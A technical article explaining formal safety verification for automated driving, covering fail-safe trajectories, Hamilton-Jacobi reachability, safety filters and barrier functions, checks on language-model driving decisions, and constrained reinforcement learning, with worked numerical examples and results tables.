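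Ignoring reaction time, the ego vehicle can hold its speed for the first 22 m, or 1.83 seconds, before it must brake. Pek calls the last moment at which a vehicle can safely abandon its plan the time-to-react. The ego vehicle seldom reaches it in ordinary traffic. If the software checks again after half a second and the other car is still travelling at 10 m/s, the other car can no longer stop before the 45 m mark. The ego vehicle can then delay braking until 2.25 seconds after the start.

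### Always keeping a way to stop

Pek and Althoff's *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* turns this into a procedure for a whole trip. An ordinary planner proposes an intended trajectory, chosen for comfort and based on what other road users will most likely do. The software keeps the part before the time-to-react and adds a fail-safe trajectory, an emergency manoeuvre that avoids every area other road users could occupy. The car may drive only on this verified combination. If the next check fails, the car continues on the previous combination, which still contains a way to stop.

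The proof is by induction, as in RSS. The car starts in a safe state with a fail-safe trajectory and keeps each one until it has another. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) uses the same argument.

For the induction to cover the whole trip, each fail-safe trajectory must end in a state from which the car can stay safe indefinitely. Pek and Althoff call the set of these states the invariably safe set. They deliberately underestimate it, because a set that is too large could include a dangerous state. Overestimating the set of places where other road users could be, by contrast, only makes the car cautious.

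A stationary car is not safe everywhere. Pek does not let the car stop inside a junction. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a study looking at new algorithm*, Harold Thimbleby of Swansea University gives the example of stationary cars on British motorways. A proof that ends with a stopped car assumes that the drivers behind will see it in time.

### Tests in Munich

*Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) demonstrated an early version of this approach in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University. The best-known demonstration is in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020). Its goal was legal safety, which means that the ego vehicle never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. In simulations of critical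 urban scenes recorded in real traffic, the car executed only safe trajectories, even when its planner ignored other road users.

In one such scene that Pek describes from the Munich area, the car has to turn left across oncoming traffic and a cycle lane. For about three seconds the software cannot rule out a collision, so the fail-safe trajectory stops the car before the junction. As soon as a cyclist has passed, the software verifies the turn and the car completes it ahead of the oncoming vehicles. With the planner that ignores other road users, the fail-safe trajectories take over more often and brake at up to 6 m/s², but the car still turns safely.

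The calculation was fast enough for use in a car. On recordings of urban traffic, Pek and Althoff measured averages of 20.1 milliseconds for predicting other road users and 16.1 milliseconds for planning the fail-safe trajectory.

The researchers also tested the method on a BMW 7-series at a fenced track in August 2018. In some of the 127 tests, the planner deliberately chose random speeds and made the car weave. Travelling at up to 15 m/s, the car braked or swerved in time to avoid stationary foam dummies of cars and pedestrians. For safety, all moving cars and pedestrians were simulated. The tests therefore show that a real car can follow the emergency manoeuvres, but not how well it detects moving traffic.

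To find out how often the software would intervene, Pek and Althoff recorded four drives by a human between Unterschleißheim, a town north of Munich, and a BMW research centre in the city. They then checked the driver's movements as if a planner had proposed them. On the drive with the most interventions, the software ran 6,157 checks and would have switched to a fail-safe trajectory after 101 of them, or 1.6%. They examined each case by hand, and their percentages correspond to these numbers:

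| Cause of the intervention | Number | Justified? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Yes |
| High uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | Yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly entering the road | 3 | Yes |
| Right-of-way rule missing from the prediction | 33 | No |
| Planning software failed to find a trajectory | 14 | No |
| Vehicle ahead left the mapped area | 7 | No |

The longest unnecessary intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%. Most unnecessary interventions came from an incomplete set of rules or from software faults, which engineers can correct.

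Outside experts expected more disruption. Benjamin Heydecker of University College London told the Science Media Centre that the method would cause low speeds and stop-go driving. John McDermid of the University of York noted that in one published example the car was on a fail-safe path more than half the time. In a university statement (TUM, 2020), Althoff said the simulations had shown no loss of driving performance. The Munich recordings support his claim for ordinary commuting, but a human was driving during them, so they do not show what would have happened if the car had braked 101 times and other drivers had reacted.

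More recent work applies the same check to decisions by large language models. In *SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025), a language model reads a description of the scene and ranks three driving decisions, such as "decelerate, follow lane". For each decision, the software computes the states the ego vehicle could reach while carrying it out and avoiding other road users. If this set becomes empty, the decision cannot be carried out safely, and the software moves on to the next.

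In one scene, the car was approaching traffic lights at 7.7 m/s when the user asked it to "drive faster". The language model's first two suggestions both involved moving into the right-hand lane, and the software rejected them because every path ended in a collision. It accepted slowing down in the same lane. When Lin and colleagues added the formal traffic rules, the software rejected that option too, because the car could not restore a safe distance without braking abruptly. The car then made a fail-safe stop.

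Lin and colleagues tested SANDRA in simulation and on recordings, but not on a vehicle. On 800 recorded urban scenes, at least one of its three suggestions was safe in 99.8% of cases. This figure uses the paths that other road users actually took, which a car on the road would not know. An over-approximation also works differently for the ego vehicle than for other road users. If the ego vehicle's enlarged reachable set is empty, the decision is certainly unsafe, but if it is not empty, a real car may still be unable to drive there. A planner therefore has to find an actual trajectory inside the set to show that the decision is safe.

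### A game against the worst opponent

Set-based prediction checks one plan or decision at a time. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes all the states from which the ego vehicle can avoid a collision, whatever the other road user does.

The method treats an encounter as a game. The ego vehicle chooses commands $u$ to keep the two vehicles apart, and an adversary chooses the other vehicle's commands $d$ to bring them together, each within its limits. Let $\ell(x)$ be the margin in state $x$, such as the gap in metres, which is negative if the vehicles overlap. The value function $V(x,t)$ is the smallest margin between time $t$ and the end of the period, $T$, when both sides play as well as they can. The ego vehicle can avoid a collision if $V$ is positive, but the adversary can force one if it is negative.

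In the one-lane example, the adversary and the ego vehicle both do best by braking as hard as possible. The other car stops after 10 m and the ego vehicle after 18 m, so the initial gap of 30 m shrinks to 22 m and $V = 22$ m. This is also the distance the ego vehicle could drive before it had to brake.

For more complicated encounters, a computer works backwards from the end of the period, where $V(x,T) = \ell(x)$. At each earlier step it computes

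$$V(x,t) = \min\Big(\ell(x),\ \max_u \min_d\, V\big(x + f(x,u,d)\,\Delta t,\ t+\Delta t\big)\Big),$$

where $f$ describes how the state changes under the two commands. The outer minimum ensures that a collision on the way still counts even if the vehicles are apart again later. As the step $\Delta t$ shrinks towards zero, this becomes the Hamilton-Jacobi equation for the game:

$$\min\Big(\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_u \min_d\, \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,d),\ \ \ell(x) - V\Big) = 0.$$

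The term $\nabla V \cdot f$ is the rate at which the value changes as the state moves.

Engineers can solve the equation before the car drives and store the results, so the software only has to look up the result for the current state. The method is also less cautious than checking a fixed plan against the same limits, because the game lets the ego vehicle respond to what the other vehicle actually does. A fixed plan must avoid everything the other vehicle might do, including mutually exclusive movements.

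### The size of the grid

The computer stores $V$ at points on a grid, and the number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A car has four state variables: two position coordinates, heading and speed. With 50 grid points for each variable, one car needs $50^4$ cells, or 6.25 million. The figures in the table are based on 4 bytes per cell.

| Model | Variables | Cells | Memory |
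|---|---|---|---|
| One car | 4 | 6.25 million | 25 MB |
| Two cars, relative coordinates | 5 | 312.5 million | 1.25 GB |
| Two cars on a straight road | 7 | 781 billion | 3.1 TB |
| Two cars, all variables | 8 | 3.9 × 10¹³ | 156 TB |
| Three cars, all variables | 12 | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | about a billion TB |

Relative coordinates help because a collision depends only on where the cars are in relation to each other. Two variables for relative position, one for relative heading and one for each car's speed are enough. This makes the grid for two cars 125,000 times smaller, so it fits on a phone instead of needing a data centre's memory.

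But relative coordinates leave out the road. A table with only these five variables could count a state as safe because the ego vehicle can escape to the left, even if a wall is there. On a straight road, representing the road's edges takes two more variables, the ego vehicle's position across the road and its heading, which increases the table's size to 3.1 TB.

Fifty points per variable is a coarse grid. Over 100 m of road, the points are about 2 m apart, roughly the width of a car. But doubling the number of points for all five variables makes the table 32 times larger. The computer also estimates $V$ between the points, so the result is strictly a guarantee only if engineers add a margin for the numerical error.

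### Ways round the grid

A simpler model with fewer variables reduces the computation needed. If the model allows everything the real vehicles can do, the guarantee still holds, but the autonomous vehicle drives more cautiously than it needs to. Set-based prediction uses this approach, computing a separate set of possible positions for each road user and checking one plan against all of them. The computation therefore grows only in proportion to the number of road users.

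Even so, the computation takes longer at a crowded junction than on an empty road, and the car needs the result while it is moving. In *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gruber and Althoff start with a coarse model that quickly gives large sets, then refine it for as long as time allows. The sets contain all the modelled behaviour at every stage, so the software can stop at any point without losing the guarantee. *Fast Direction-Conditioned Reachability for Motion Prediction Under Model Uncertainty* (2026) aims to speed up the calculation when the motion model is uncertain.

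Another option is to solve the Hamilton-Jacobi game for two vehicles and use the same table for each neighbour in turn. This makes ten neighbours computationally feasible, but the guarantee no longer covers all the neighbours at once. The table may classify the ego vehicle as safe from a car ahead because it can brake, and safe from a lorry behind because it can accelerate, but the vehicle cannot do both at the same time. RSS avoids such conflicts through its choice of responses.

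A neural network can replace the grid. It takes a state and outputs an estimate of $V$, and training adjusts the network until the estimate roughly satisfies the equation at millions of sampled states. Memory then depends on the size of the network. Bansal and Tomlin introduced one such method, DeepReach, in 2021. It handled driving problems with nine and ten variables, including one with three vehicles. A grid with 50 points for each of nine variables would take almost 8,000 TB.

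The estimate may be wrong anywhere between the samples, so the network alone cannot guarantee safety. Engineers can test it by simulating states that it rates as safe. If 10,000 randomly chosen states produce no collision, engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of such states are unsafe. This bound applies only to states drawn in the same way, and real traffic may bring the car into the unsafe ones far more often. The simulated adversary must also make the worst possible moves, which the network finds only approximately.

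### When the sets fill the road

In the one-lane example, the other car could occupy 17.5 m of road in the first second, 40.6 m in the third and 107 m in the seventh. Pek and Althoff assume that pedestrians on the pavement accelerate at no more than 0.6 m/s² and move no faster than 2 m/s. If pedestrians could cross wherever they liked, one standing a metre from the kerb could be anywhere in a 3.5 m lane within four seconds. A car that had to avoid all these places for long enough would have no way forward on a busy street, a problem robotics researchers call freezing. Similarly, Krasowski argues that if specifications are too loose, standing still may be the only action that software can verify at an urban junction.

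Predicting over a shorter period makes the sets smaller, but the car must still be able to stop within that period. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* relates this to comfort. From 50 km/h, a car that brakes gently at 2 m/s² takes seven seconds to stop, and the software has to predict traffic for all of that time. The study uses 4 m/s² as a compromise, which halves the time.

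*Comprehensive Reactive Safety* (2022) criticises shortening the period just to keep the sets manageable, because this makes the planner brittle. It also argues that formal traffic rules have not solved the problem, since researchers have mostly used simple ones about driving direction and safe distance. It proposes planning a strategy for how the car would respond to different developments, so that no single path has to be safe in all of them.

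In SANDRA's simulated drives, Lin and colleagues predict the most likely movements of other road users three seconds ahead, but compute all their possible movements only 1.6 seconds ahead. A car that brakes at 6 m/s², the limit in those tests, needs 2.3 seconds to stop from 50 km/h. The check on the decision therefore cannot show that the car is able to stop, so a separate fail-safe trajectory has to show this.

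The fail-safe method eases the problem because the ego vehicle only needs a safe way to stop, not advance proof that its whole route is safe. In a lane change that Pek examined, a car approaching from behind in the left lane could have accelerated and caused a collision. The ego vehicle began to move over anyway because it could still swerve back. When the software checked again 0.6 seconds later, there was still enough room, and the ego vehicle completed the change without using a fail-safe trajectory.

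### Reactions between road users

Set-based prediction mostly computes each road user's set separately, ignoring how road users affect each other. A car stuck behind a bus cannot drive through it, but leaving out the bus doesn't weaken the guarantee, because it only makes the car's set larger. A driver who sees the ego vehicle signal may also slow down to let it in, but the prediction ignores this, so the ego vehicle cannot rely on it.

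Pek includes reactions where the rules require them. He assumes that a driver behind the ego vehicle in the same lane will keep a safe distance, so that driver's set ends just behind the ego vehicle. Without this assumption, any car following closely could make the ego vehicle's braking unsafe. Drivers in the recorded merging scenes were often too close, which suggests that the assumption regularly fails.

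The objection that RSS ignores crashes between other vehicles applies here too. Ron Chrisley of the University of Sussex told the Science Media Centre that the 2020 study considered only collisions involving the automated vehicle. A full game between all the vehicles could include the automated vehicle's effects on other drivers, but solving it on a grid would take a billion terabytes even for three cars.

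### Hidden pedestrians

Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects road users as soon as they enter its field of view. To account for those still out of view, software can place a hypothetical road user at every edge of the visible area and compute where that person or vehicle could go.

Consider a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van, one metre from the ego vehicle's path, at 2 m/s. The car has half a second before they reach its path. It takes 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes at 4 m/s². Wherever the car is when the pedestrian appears, it must be able either to stop before the crossing point or to pass it first. Even if the car had no length, its speed $v$ would have to satisfy

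$$0.3\,v + \frac{v^2}{8} \le 0.5\,v,$$

where the left side is the stopping distance and the right side is how far the car travels before the pedestrian arrives. The highest permitted speed is 1.6 m/s, or about 6 km/h. A car that followed this rule would pass every parked van at walking pace.

With three metres between the van's edge and the car's path, the pedestrian needs 1.5 seconds to reach that path, and the car can drive much faster, at up to 9.6 m/s (35 km/h). A narrow street may not have that much room, and designers then have to either limit the car to walking pace or assume, as RSS does, that people do not run out from behind vans.

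### Likely and possible behaviour

Most planners avoid these difficulties by predicting what other road users will probably do. In the one-lane example, the other car will probably continue at 10 m/s, so the plan to hold 12 m/s for three seconds looks safe. If the other car brakes hard at the start and the ego vehicle does not revise its plan, the ego vehicle will be 4 m behind a stationary car after three seconds. Even if it then brakes fully, it will hit the car at 38 km/h.

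A planner can instead use a region that contains the other road user with a stated probability. These regions are smaller than reachable sets, but the chance that at least one of them is wrong grows with the number of road users. The probabilities are also estimated from past traffic, where the emergencies that matter most are rare. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) presents a method that learns reachable sets while the car drives, so that the car can be less cautious. If a learned set includes only the kinds of movement seen so far, it leaves out an emergency stop by a driver who has not yet made one.

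Pek and Althoff plan the comfortable intended trajectory using the likely behaviour of other road users, and the fail-safe trajectory using their possible behaviour. A wrong guess about what is likely therefore makes the ride somewhat slower and less comfortable but does not affect the safety guarantee.

However, their method counts behaviour as possible only if it follows the traffic rules. People break those rules every day, so some likely behaviour lies outside the sets. Chrisley objected that a system based on how people actually behave could prevent collisions that this one would not. The software enlarges a person's set once it detects them breaking a rule, but by then there may be little time to react.

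In one of Pek's recorded scenes, a pedestrian looks at his phone and then walks into the road. Under the normal rules, the prediction would have kept him on the pavement, so the researchers removed the rule against crossing for him in advance, and the simulated car slowed down in time. Pek suggests that a separate prediction module could decide when to remove the rule while the car is driving. Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield doubted that a car's sensors could detect that someone was looking at a phone, and pointed out that pedestrians behave unexpectedly in many other ways.

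## Correcting unsafe commands while the car drives

Pek and Althoff's software lets an ordinary planner drive and takes over only when a plan fails the check. Engineers call this kind of component a safety filter. It is simpler than the planner, and engineers have verified that it works correctly before it passes on or replaces the planner's commands. The proof concerns only the filter, the vehicle and the assumptions about traffic, so the planner can be a neural network that nobody understands in detail, and engineers can retrain the planner without repeating the proof.

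Depending on the design, a filter can hand control to a backup controller, remove unsafe actions before the planner chooses, or change the command by the smallest amount that makes it safe.

### Handing over to a backup controller

The simplex architecture consists of an advanced controller, a simple baseline controller and a decision module that switches between them. If the decision module uses RSS, it compares the gap with the required distance, and the baseline controller carries out the proper response. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* proves this arrangement safe without modeling the advanced controller.

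The same study layers two backups for the pull-over manoeuvre. The first follows goal-aware RSS and brings the car to its stopping place as long as the other cars hold their speed. If another car changes speed, the second backup takes over and applies only the basic rule for following distance, which keeps the car safe but may cause it to miss its stopping place. The proof for this case no longer assumes constant speeds, but it does assume that nobody runs into the car from behind.

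Returning control to the planner is harder than taking it, because if the backup does so as soon as the gap is long enough, the planner may immediately shorten the gap again, and the two controllers could alternate forever. The study therefore requires a larger margin for returning control than for taking it. It also adds a counter or a timer to prove that the switching ends. With the counter, the backup keeps control permanently after a set number of switches. With the timer, the backup drives for a minimum period at each takeover and keeps control after a deadline.

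The researchers simulated this design with a prototype planner from Mazda, and no collisions occurred. In one run, the car was accelerating to merge in front of another vehicle when a third vehicle braked for half a second. The car braked, waited, and then merged as planned. When the third vehicle braked for two seconds instead, the gap was gone, so the car merged behind the second vehicle. It reached its stopping place both times.

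### Removing unsafe actions from a menu

Some learned planners choose from a short list of actions. A filter can remove the unsafe ones before the planner chooses, which researchers call shielding or action masking.

Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019) applied this to a left turn at a junction without traffic lights, with one other car and one pedestrian, in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. Their program could make the car brake at 4 or 2 m/s², hold its speed, or accelerate at 2 m/s². The specification required a probability above 0.9999 of completing the turn without a collision.

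For each state $s$ and action $a$, they calculated the best achievable probability of meeting the specification:

$$P(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \Pr(s' \mid s,a)\ \max_{a'} P(s',a').$$

The sum covers every state $s'$ that could come next. The calculation starts with a probability of one for states where the turn is complete and zero for collisions, then repeats until the values converge. An action is allowed if its value exceeds 0.9999. If no action meets that threshold, the car takes the one with the highest value.

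Bouton and colleagues used a grid on which the ego vehicle has 204 possible states, the other car 793 and the pedestrian 145, giving about 23 million combinations. Instead of covering all of these in one table, they made one table for the ego vehicle and the other car and another for the ego vehicle and the pedestrian, which together need only about 191,000 combinations. They allowed an action if both tables permitted it, and had the ego vehicle brake hard if no action met that condition. Using separate tables weakens the guarantee, because each assumes that the ego vehicle will afterwards do whatever is best for that one road user. The researchers also rely on hard braking always being safe in this scenario, which would not be true with a lorry close behind.

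They ran 10,000 simulations of each policy with both road users present:

| Policy | Collisions | Average steps to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 3.62% | 42 |
| Learned, full menu | 0.96% | 22 |
| Random choice from the safe menu | 0% | 87 |
| Learned, safe menu | 0% | 28 |

The car avoided collisions even when it chose at random among the actions the filter allowed, so the filter kept it safe and it needed learning only for speed. Penalizing collisions was a poor substitute for the filter. When the researchers raised the collision penalty to five times the reward for finishing, the policy that could choose any action never left its starting position.

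The simulations cannot confirm the 0.9999 figure, because a policy that crashed once in 10,000 turns on average would still have a 37% chance of completing 10,000 turns without a crash. The guarantee also depends on the model of how people move, which Bouton and colleagues say must be conservative for the result to hold on real roads. In their study, the ego vehicle always has correct information about which way the other car will turn.

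Predicting a few seconds ahead takes less computation than building a table for every state. Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, assumed that other cars keep a constant speed and surrounded each predicted position with a region of uncertainty that grows with time. Their program could wait or enter the junction at one of three accelerations, and the filter removed any acceleration that would make the predicted regions overlap.

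Researchers trained networks on 20,000 simulated turns each and recorded no collisions. One network learned to keep as far as possible from other cars. It often waited slightly longer than necessary in light traffic but took the first safe gap in heavy traffic. They then tested it on an autonomous vehicle at a T-junction in Mountain View, California.

Isele and colleagues assume that other drivers are not hostile and try to protect themselves. Their probability bound is loose because it assumes little about how the errors are distributed. In their example, each vehicle has a chance of up to about 0.9% of leaving its safety margin. With ten vehicles, the bound is about 9% per manoeuvre, so the clean training record is much better than the theory guarantees.

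### Changing the command as little as possible

A menu with four entries makes for jerky driving. A control barrier function allows finer corrections. It is a function $h(x)$ of the state that is non-negative in the safe region, and the filter accepts a command $u$ only if

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\gamma\, h(x),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\gamma$ is a positive number called the gain. Well inside the safe region, $h$ may fall quickly. At the edge, where $h = 0$, it may not fall at all. If the condition holds at every moment, $h$ never drops below $h(0)\,e^{-\gamma t}$, so a car that starts in the safe region stays there.

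The filter then looks for the permitted command closest to the planner's proposal $u_{\text{plan}}$:

$$\min_u\ \lVert u - u_{\text{plan}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x)\cdot f(x,u) \ge -\gamma\, h(x), \qquad u_{\min} \le u \le u_{\max}.$$

Here $f$ is the model of how the state changes, so $\nabla h \cdot f$ equals $\dot h$. For most vehicle models, the condition is linear in $u$, and a computer can solve the problem in every control cycle.

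Take a car that should stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the one in front. Let $g$ be the gap, $v$ the ego vehicle's speed, $v_f$ the leader's speed and $a$ the ego vehicle's acceleration. Then

$$h = g - 1.8\,v, \qquad \dot h = v_f - v - 1.8\,a.$$

With a gain of 1 per second, the condition becomes

$$a \le \frac{(v_f - v) + (g - 1.8\,v)}{1.8}.$$

Suppose the ego vehicle travels at 25 m/s and the leader at 20 m/s.

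| Gap | $h$ | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 15 m | 5.6 m/s² |
| 50 m | 5 m | 0 |
| 46 m | 1 m | −2.2 m/s² |
| 45 m | 0 | −2.8 m/s² |

At 60 m, the filter leaves any normal command unchanged. At 50 m, it changes a request to accelerate into a request to hold speed, but leaves a request to brake unchanged. At 46 m, the car must brake at 2.2 m/s² or more.

The speed term in $h$ is necessary because the filter works by adjusting the acceleration. If $h$ were just the gap, its rate of change would be $v_f - v$, which does not contain the acceleration. High-order barrier functions handle this case by placing a similar condition on the rate of change.

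The three designs correct the same mistake by different amounts. Suppose the planner asks to hold 25 m/s at a gap of 46 m, and each filter uses the condition above:

| Filter | Resulting command |
|---|---|
| Backup controller that always brakes at 6 m/s² | −6 m/s² |
| Menu of −4, −2, 0 and +2 m/s² | −4 m/s² |
| Barrier function | −2.2 m/s² |

A barrier function corrects commands more gently than a backup controller, but it is harder to design. A backup controller needs one proven manoeuvre, while a barrier function must leave at least one usable command in every state it classes as safe.

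### When no command satisfies the condition

On ice, the same car may be able to brake at only 1 m/s². At a gap of 46 m, it needs to brake at 2.2 m/s² to satisfy the condition, so the optimisation problem has no solution. The car is still in the supposedly safe region, since $h$ is 1 m.

Infeasibility ends the guarantee but does not always lead to a crash. If the car brakes as hard as it can and the leader holds 20 m/s, $h$ becomes negative after a third of a second, but the gap never falls below 33.5 m. If the leader also brakes at 1 m/s², the car stays 5 m/s faster and hits the leader after about nine seconds.

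The fault is in the choice of $h$. A barrier function is valid only if, in every state it classes as safe, some command within the vehicle's limits satisfies the condition. The 1.8-second rule fails this test even on a dry road. A car approaching a stationary queue at 25 m/s would have to brake at 13.9 m/s² when the gap reaches 45 m, which is more than the best brakes can achieve.

For a leader that holds its speed, a valid choice when the ego vehicle is the faster car is

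$$h = g - \frac{(v - v_f)^2}{2b},$$

where $b$ is the hardest braking the ego vehicle can achieve. It subtracts the distance the ego vehicle needs to match the leader's speed. A leader that may brake requires a longer distance, such as the one in RSS. Either way, the filter needs a figure for the available braking, and a figure for dry asphalt makes the barrier invalid on ice.

Unlike the basic RSS responses, barriers that are each valid alone can also conflict. Suppose a lorry travelling at 27 m/s is 5 m behind the ego vehicle, and another barrier keeps the time to collision with it above 1.8 seconds. With the same gain, that barrier requires the ego vehicle to accelerate at 0.3 m/s² or more, while the barrier for the car 46 m ahead requires it to brake at 2.2 m/s².

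Engineers often let the optimisation break a condition at a high penalty so that the filter always returns a command, but the car then has no proof of safety for that command. They can also rank the conditions, for example by giving the car ahead priority over the lorry, which determines who bears the risk.

A barrier for dense traffic would have to account for all the neighbours, the road edges and the limits of the brakes and tyres at once. The value function from the Hamilton-Jacobi game does this exactly, but its grid is too large to store even for three cars, so engineers write barriers by hand for particular situations. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) uses barrier functions designed to be recursively feasible, meaning that if the filter has a solution now, it will also have one at the next step.

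### Reachable sets around a learned policy

A command filter can use reachable sets instead of a hand-written barrier. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, Wang and Althoff built such a filter for a neural network that learns by trial and error without a model of traffic.

The network proposes a trajectory for the next two seconds. The filter computes where other vehicles could be during that time and where the ego vehicle could go without colliding with them. Among the trajectories that stay in this free space and end in the invariably safe set, it then searches for the one closest to the proposal. To keep the calculation simple, it plans movement along the lane first and sideways movement second. When the ego vehicle moves into a gap in another lane, the filter keeps a safe distance from the vehicles in front and behind.

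The researchers used 2,816 scenarios of 40 seconds from highD, the German motorway recordings. In each, they removed one recorded vehicle and put the ego vehicle in its place. They first drove every scenario with random commands:

| Outcome with random commands | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| No safe lengthways trajectory at the start | 16.5% |
| No safe sideways trajectory at the start | 1.1% |
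| Another vehicle caused a collision | 11.5% |
| Reached the goal | 23.8% |
| Ran out of time | 47.1% |

In about one in six scenarios, the filter could find no safe trajectory from the position a human driver had been in, probably because people follow more closely than it allows. Wang and Althoff dropped these scenarios, which left 2,352.

During training on the remaining scenarios, the filtered network never caused a collision or left the road, and learned much faster than an unfiltered one. An unfiltered network with the same vehicle model crashed or left the road almost every time during the first third of its training. Krasowski observes that random exploration conflicts with safety guarantees, which is why most such training takes place in simulation. A filter that works from the first attempt could allow some of this training to move to real vehicles.

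Wang and Althoff's prototype is still too slow to correct unsafe commands while the car drives. It took 473 milliseconds on average on a server processor, but the car was supposed to replan every 400 milliseconds. They expect to save time by removing the Python parts.

They also tested an earlier filter by Wang that uses control barrier functions, again with random commands. As they lengthened the planning period from 0.04 to 4 seconds, the older filter let the car cause a collision or leave the road more often, and in some scenarios it found no solution even after relaxing its conditions. With the reachability filter, the car never caused a collision or left the road at any planning period, although this filter also found no safe trajectory at the start of some scenarios. But the older filter was designed for a single time step, and it assumes that vehicles ahead brake as hard as they can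 and stay in their lanes, which is wrong when a vehicle changes lane. The comparison therefore reflects how each filter predicts traffic as much as how it corrects commands.

### Screening a language model's decisions

SANDRA, which checks driving decisions proposed by a language model, combines a menu with reachable sets. Lin and colleagues tested it on recorded scenes, where the other vehicles could not respond to its choices, so they also tested it in a motorway simulator where other cars react. There they compared it with DiLu, a language-model driver that learns from a memory of past drives but has no formal check. Each version made 30 six-second drives in each of three traffic settings.

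| Version | Runs without a collision, by setting | Steps with emergency braking | Average distance, by setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 93%, 53%, 77% | – | 117, 95, 102 m |
| SANDRA, likely movements of other cars | 83%, 73%, 83% | 7% | 114, 94, 99 m |
| SANDRA, all possible movements | 100%, 100%, 100% | 4–8% | 114, 89, 86 m |
| SANDRA, all possible movements and traffic rules | 100%, 100%, 100% | 26–27% | 86, 70, 72 m |

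A filter that considered only likely movements did worse than DiLu in the lightest traffic. Considering all possible movements prevented every collision and, in the lightest traffic, only slightly reduced the distance driven. The 90 successful runs total nine minutes of driving, so they support the proof but add little evidence about rare events.

The check took 0.033 seconds on average. GPT-4o, the language model in these tests, took 5.56 seconds per decision, during which a car at 25 m/s travels 139 m. A smaller model running locally took 0.67 seconds. Checking all 12 possible decisions without a language model was faster than waiting for either model, so a language model is useful only if it picks better decisions than a simple search of the safe ones.

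### Harsh braking, frequent corrections and reliance

A filter that brakes suddenly may avoid the car ahead but surprise the driver behind. Suppose the ego vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² from 25 m/s, and a driver 10 m behind reacts after one second and brakes equally hard. They collide 2.2 seconds after the ego vehicle starts braking. If the ego vehicle brakes at 2.2 m/s² instead and the driver responds the same way, the driver has about five seconds before a collision, which is enough time to notice the problem and brake harder.

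The experiments give only indirect evidence on this risk. In Wang and Althoff's tests, other vehicles caused a collision in 11.5% of scenarios, but the ego vehicle drove at random and the recorded vehicles could not react to it. In SANDRA's lightest traffic, the version without traffic rules braked abruptly without justification in almost half of all steps. Adding the rules appeared to cut this to about a sixth, but the formula counts any emergency manoeuvre by the filter as justified, and the version with rules made far more of them. Lin and colleagues explain that most runs began with the ego vehicle too close to the car ahead, so it had to brake during the first steps.

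Engineers can make corrections gentler by starting them earlier. In the car-following example, lowering the gain from 1 to 0.5 requires braking at 1.4 m/s² at a gap of 50 m, where the original filter would still let the car hold its speed. The filter then intervenes more often. Engineers can also train the planner to avoid disrupting the drivers behind. Isele and colleagues trained a network that earned one point for completing the turn and lost a tenth of a point for every step in which another car had to brake. In 1,000 test turns, it made other cars brake less than the network trained to keep its distance.

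Further training can also reduce the number of commands that need correcting. After Lin and colleagues trained two language models further on recorded motorway driving, more than 99% of the models' first suggestions for the 800 urban scenes passed the check. In over 98% of the training examples, the car stayed in its lane, so the models may mainly have learned to suggest the most cautious option.

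Training behind a filter can leave a policy dependent on it. Bouton and colleagues note that their program never visits the dangerous states, so it never learns accurate values for them. They consider this acceptable because the filter also chooses the action in those states, and they keep it on after training. This becomes a problem if the filter fails or uses a wrong braking figure, because the policy has never had to avoid a crash by itself. The software can worsen this dependence if it credits the planner's original command with the good result of the corrected one, because the policy then learns that reckless commands are harmless.

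One way to keep a policy from depending on the filter is to reduce its reward in proportion to how much the filter changes each command. Another is to build the barrier condition into the learning process. *CBF-RL* (2025) applies a barrier-function filter during training, and *Beyond Safety Filtering* (2026) uses barrier functions to inform what connected vehicles learn. Engineers can test for dependence by switching the filter off in simulation and counting the crashes. A policy that does well in this test still needs the filter on the road, because only the filter comes with a proof.

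## Training a driving policy under safety constraints

Constrained training is meant to produce a policy that rarely chooses commands a safety filter would have to correct. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program drives many practice trips, called episodes, and adjusts its policy so that actions followed by more reward become more likely.

The simplest way to discourage crashes is to deduct points for them. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, trained policies to cross a simulated junction without traffic lights. Their reward included 50 points for reaching the destination and a deduction of 50 for a collision. If these were the only terms and every crossing ended in arrival or collision, entering the junction would score more on average than waiting forever as long as the chance of arriving was above 50%.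 Raising the deduction to 4,950 points would raise that threshold to 99%.

The collision penalty only sets how heavily collisions count against arrivals. The number of collisions also depends on the traffic and the rest of the reward, so engineers have to train a policy and count them. A large penalty can also make the car stop altogether, as happened at the junction Bouton and colleagues studied.

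### A reward to maximise and a cost to limit

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps danger separate from reward. After each action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, the program receives a reward $r$ and a cost $c$, and it looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d .$$

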